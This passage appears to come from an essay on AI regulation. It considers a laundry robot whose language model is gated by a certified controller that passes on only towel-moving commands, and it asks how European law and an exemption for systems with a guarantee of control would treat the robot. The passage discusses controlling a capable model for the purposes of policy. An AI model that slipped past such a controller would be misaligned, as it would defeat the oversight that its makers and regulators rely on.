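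A robot's list of permitted commands could serve both approaches. Suppose a laundry robot contains a leading language model, but a certified controller passes on only the commands for moving towels. European law could treat that list as the robot's defined task. Aguirre's exemption for narrow AI wouldn't cover the robot, because it applies only to systems designed and trained for a few tasks. The maker would have to use the exemption for systems with a guarantee of control, and prove that the controller never passes on any other command.
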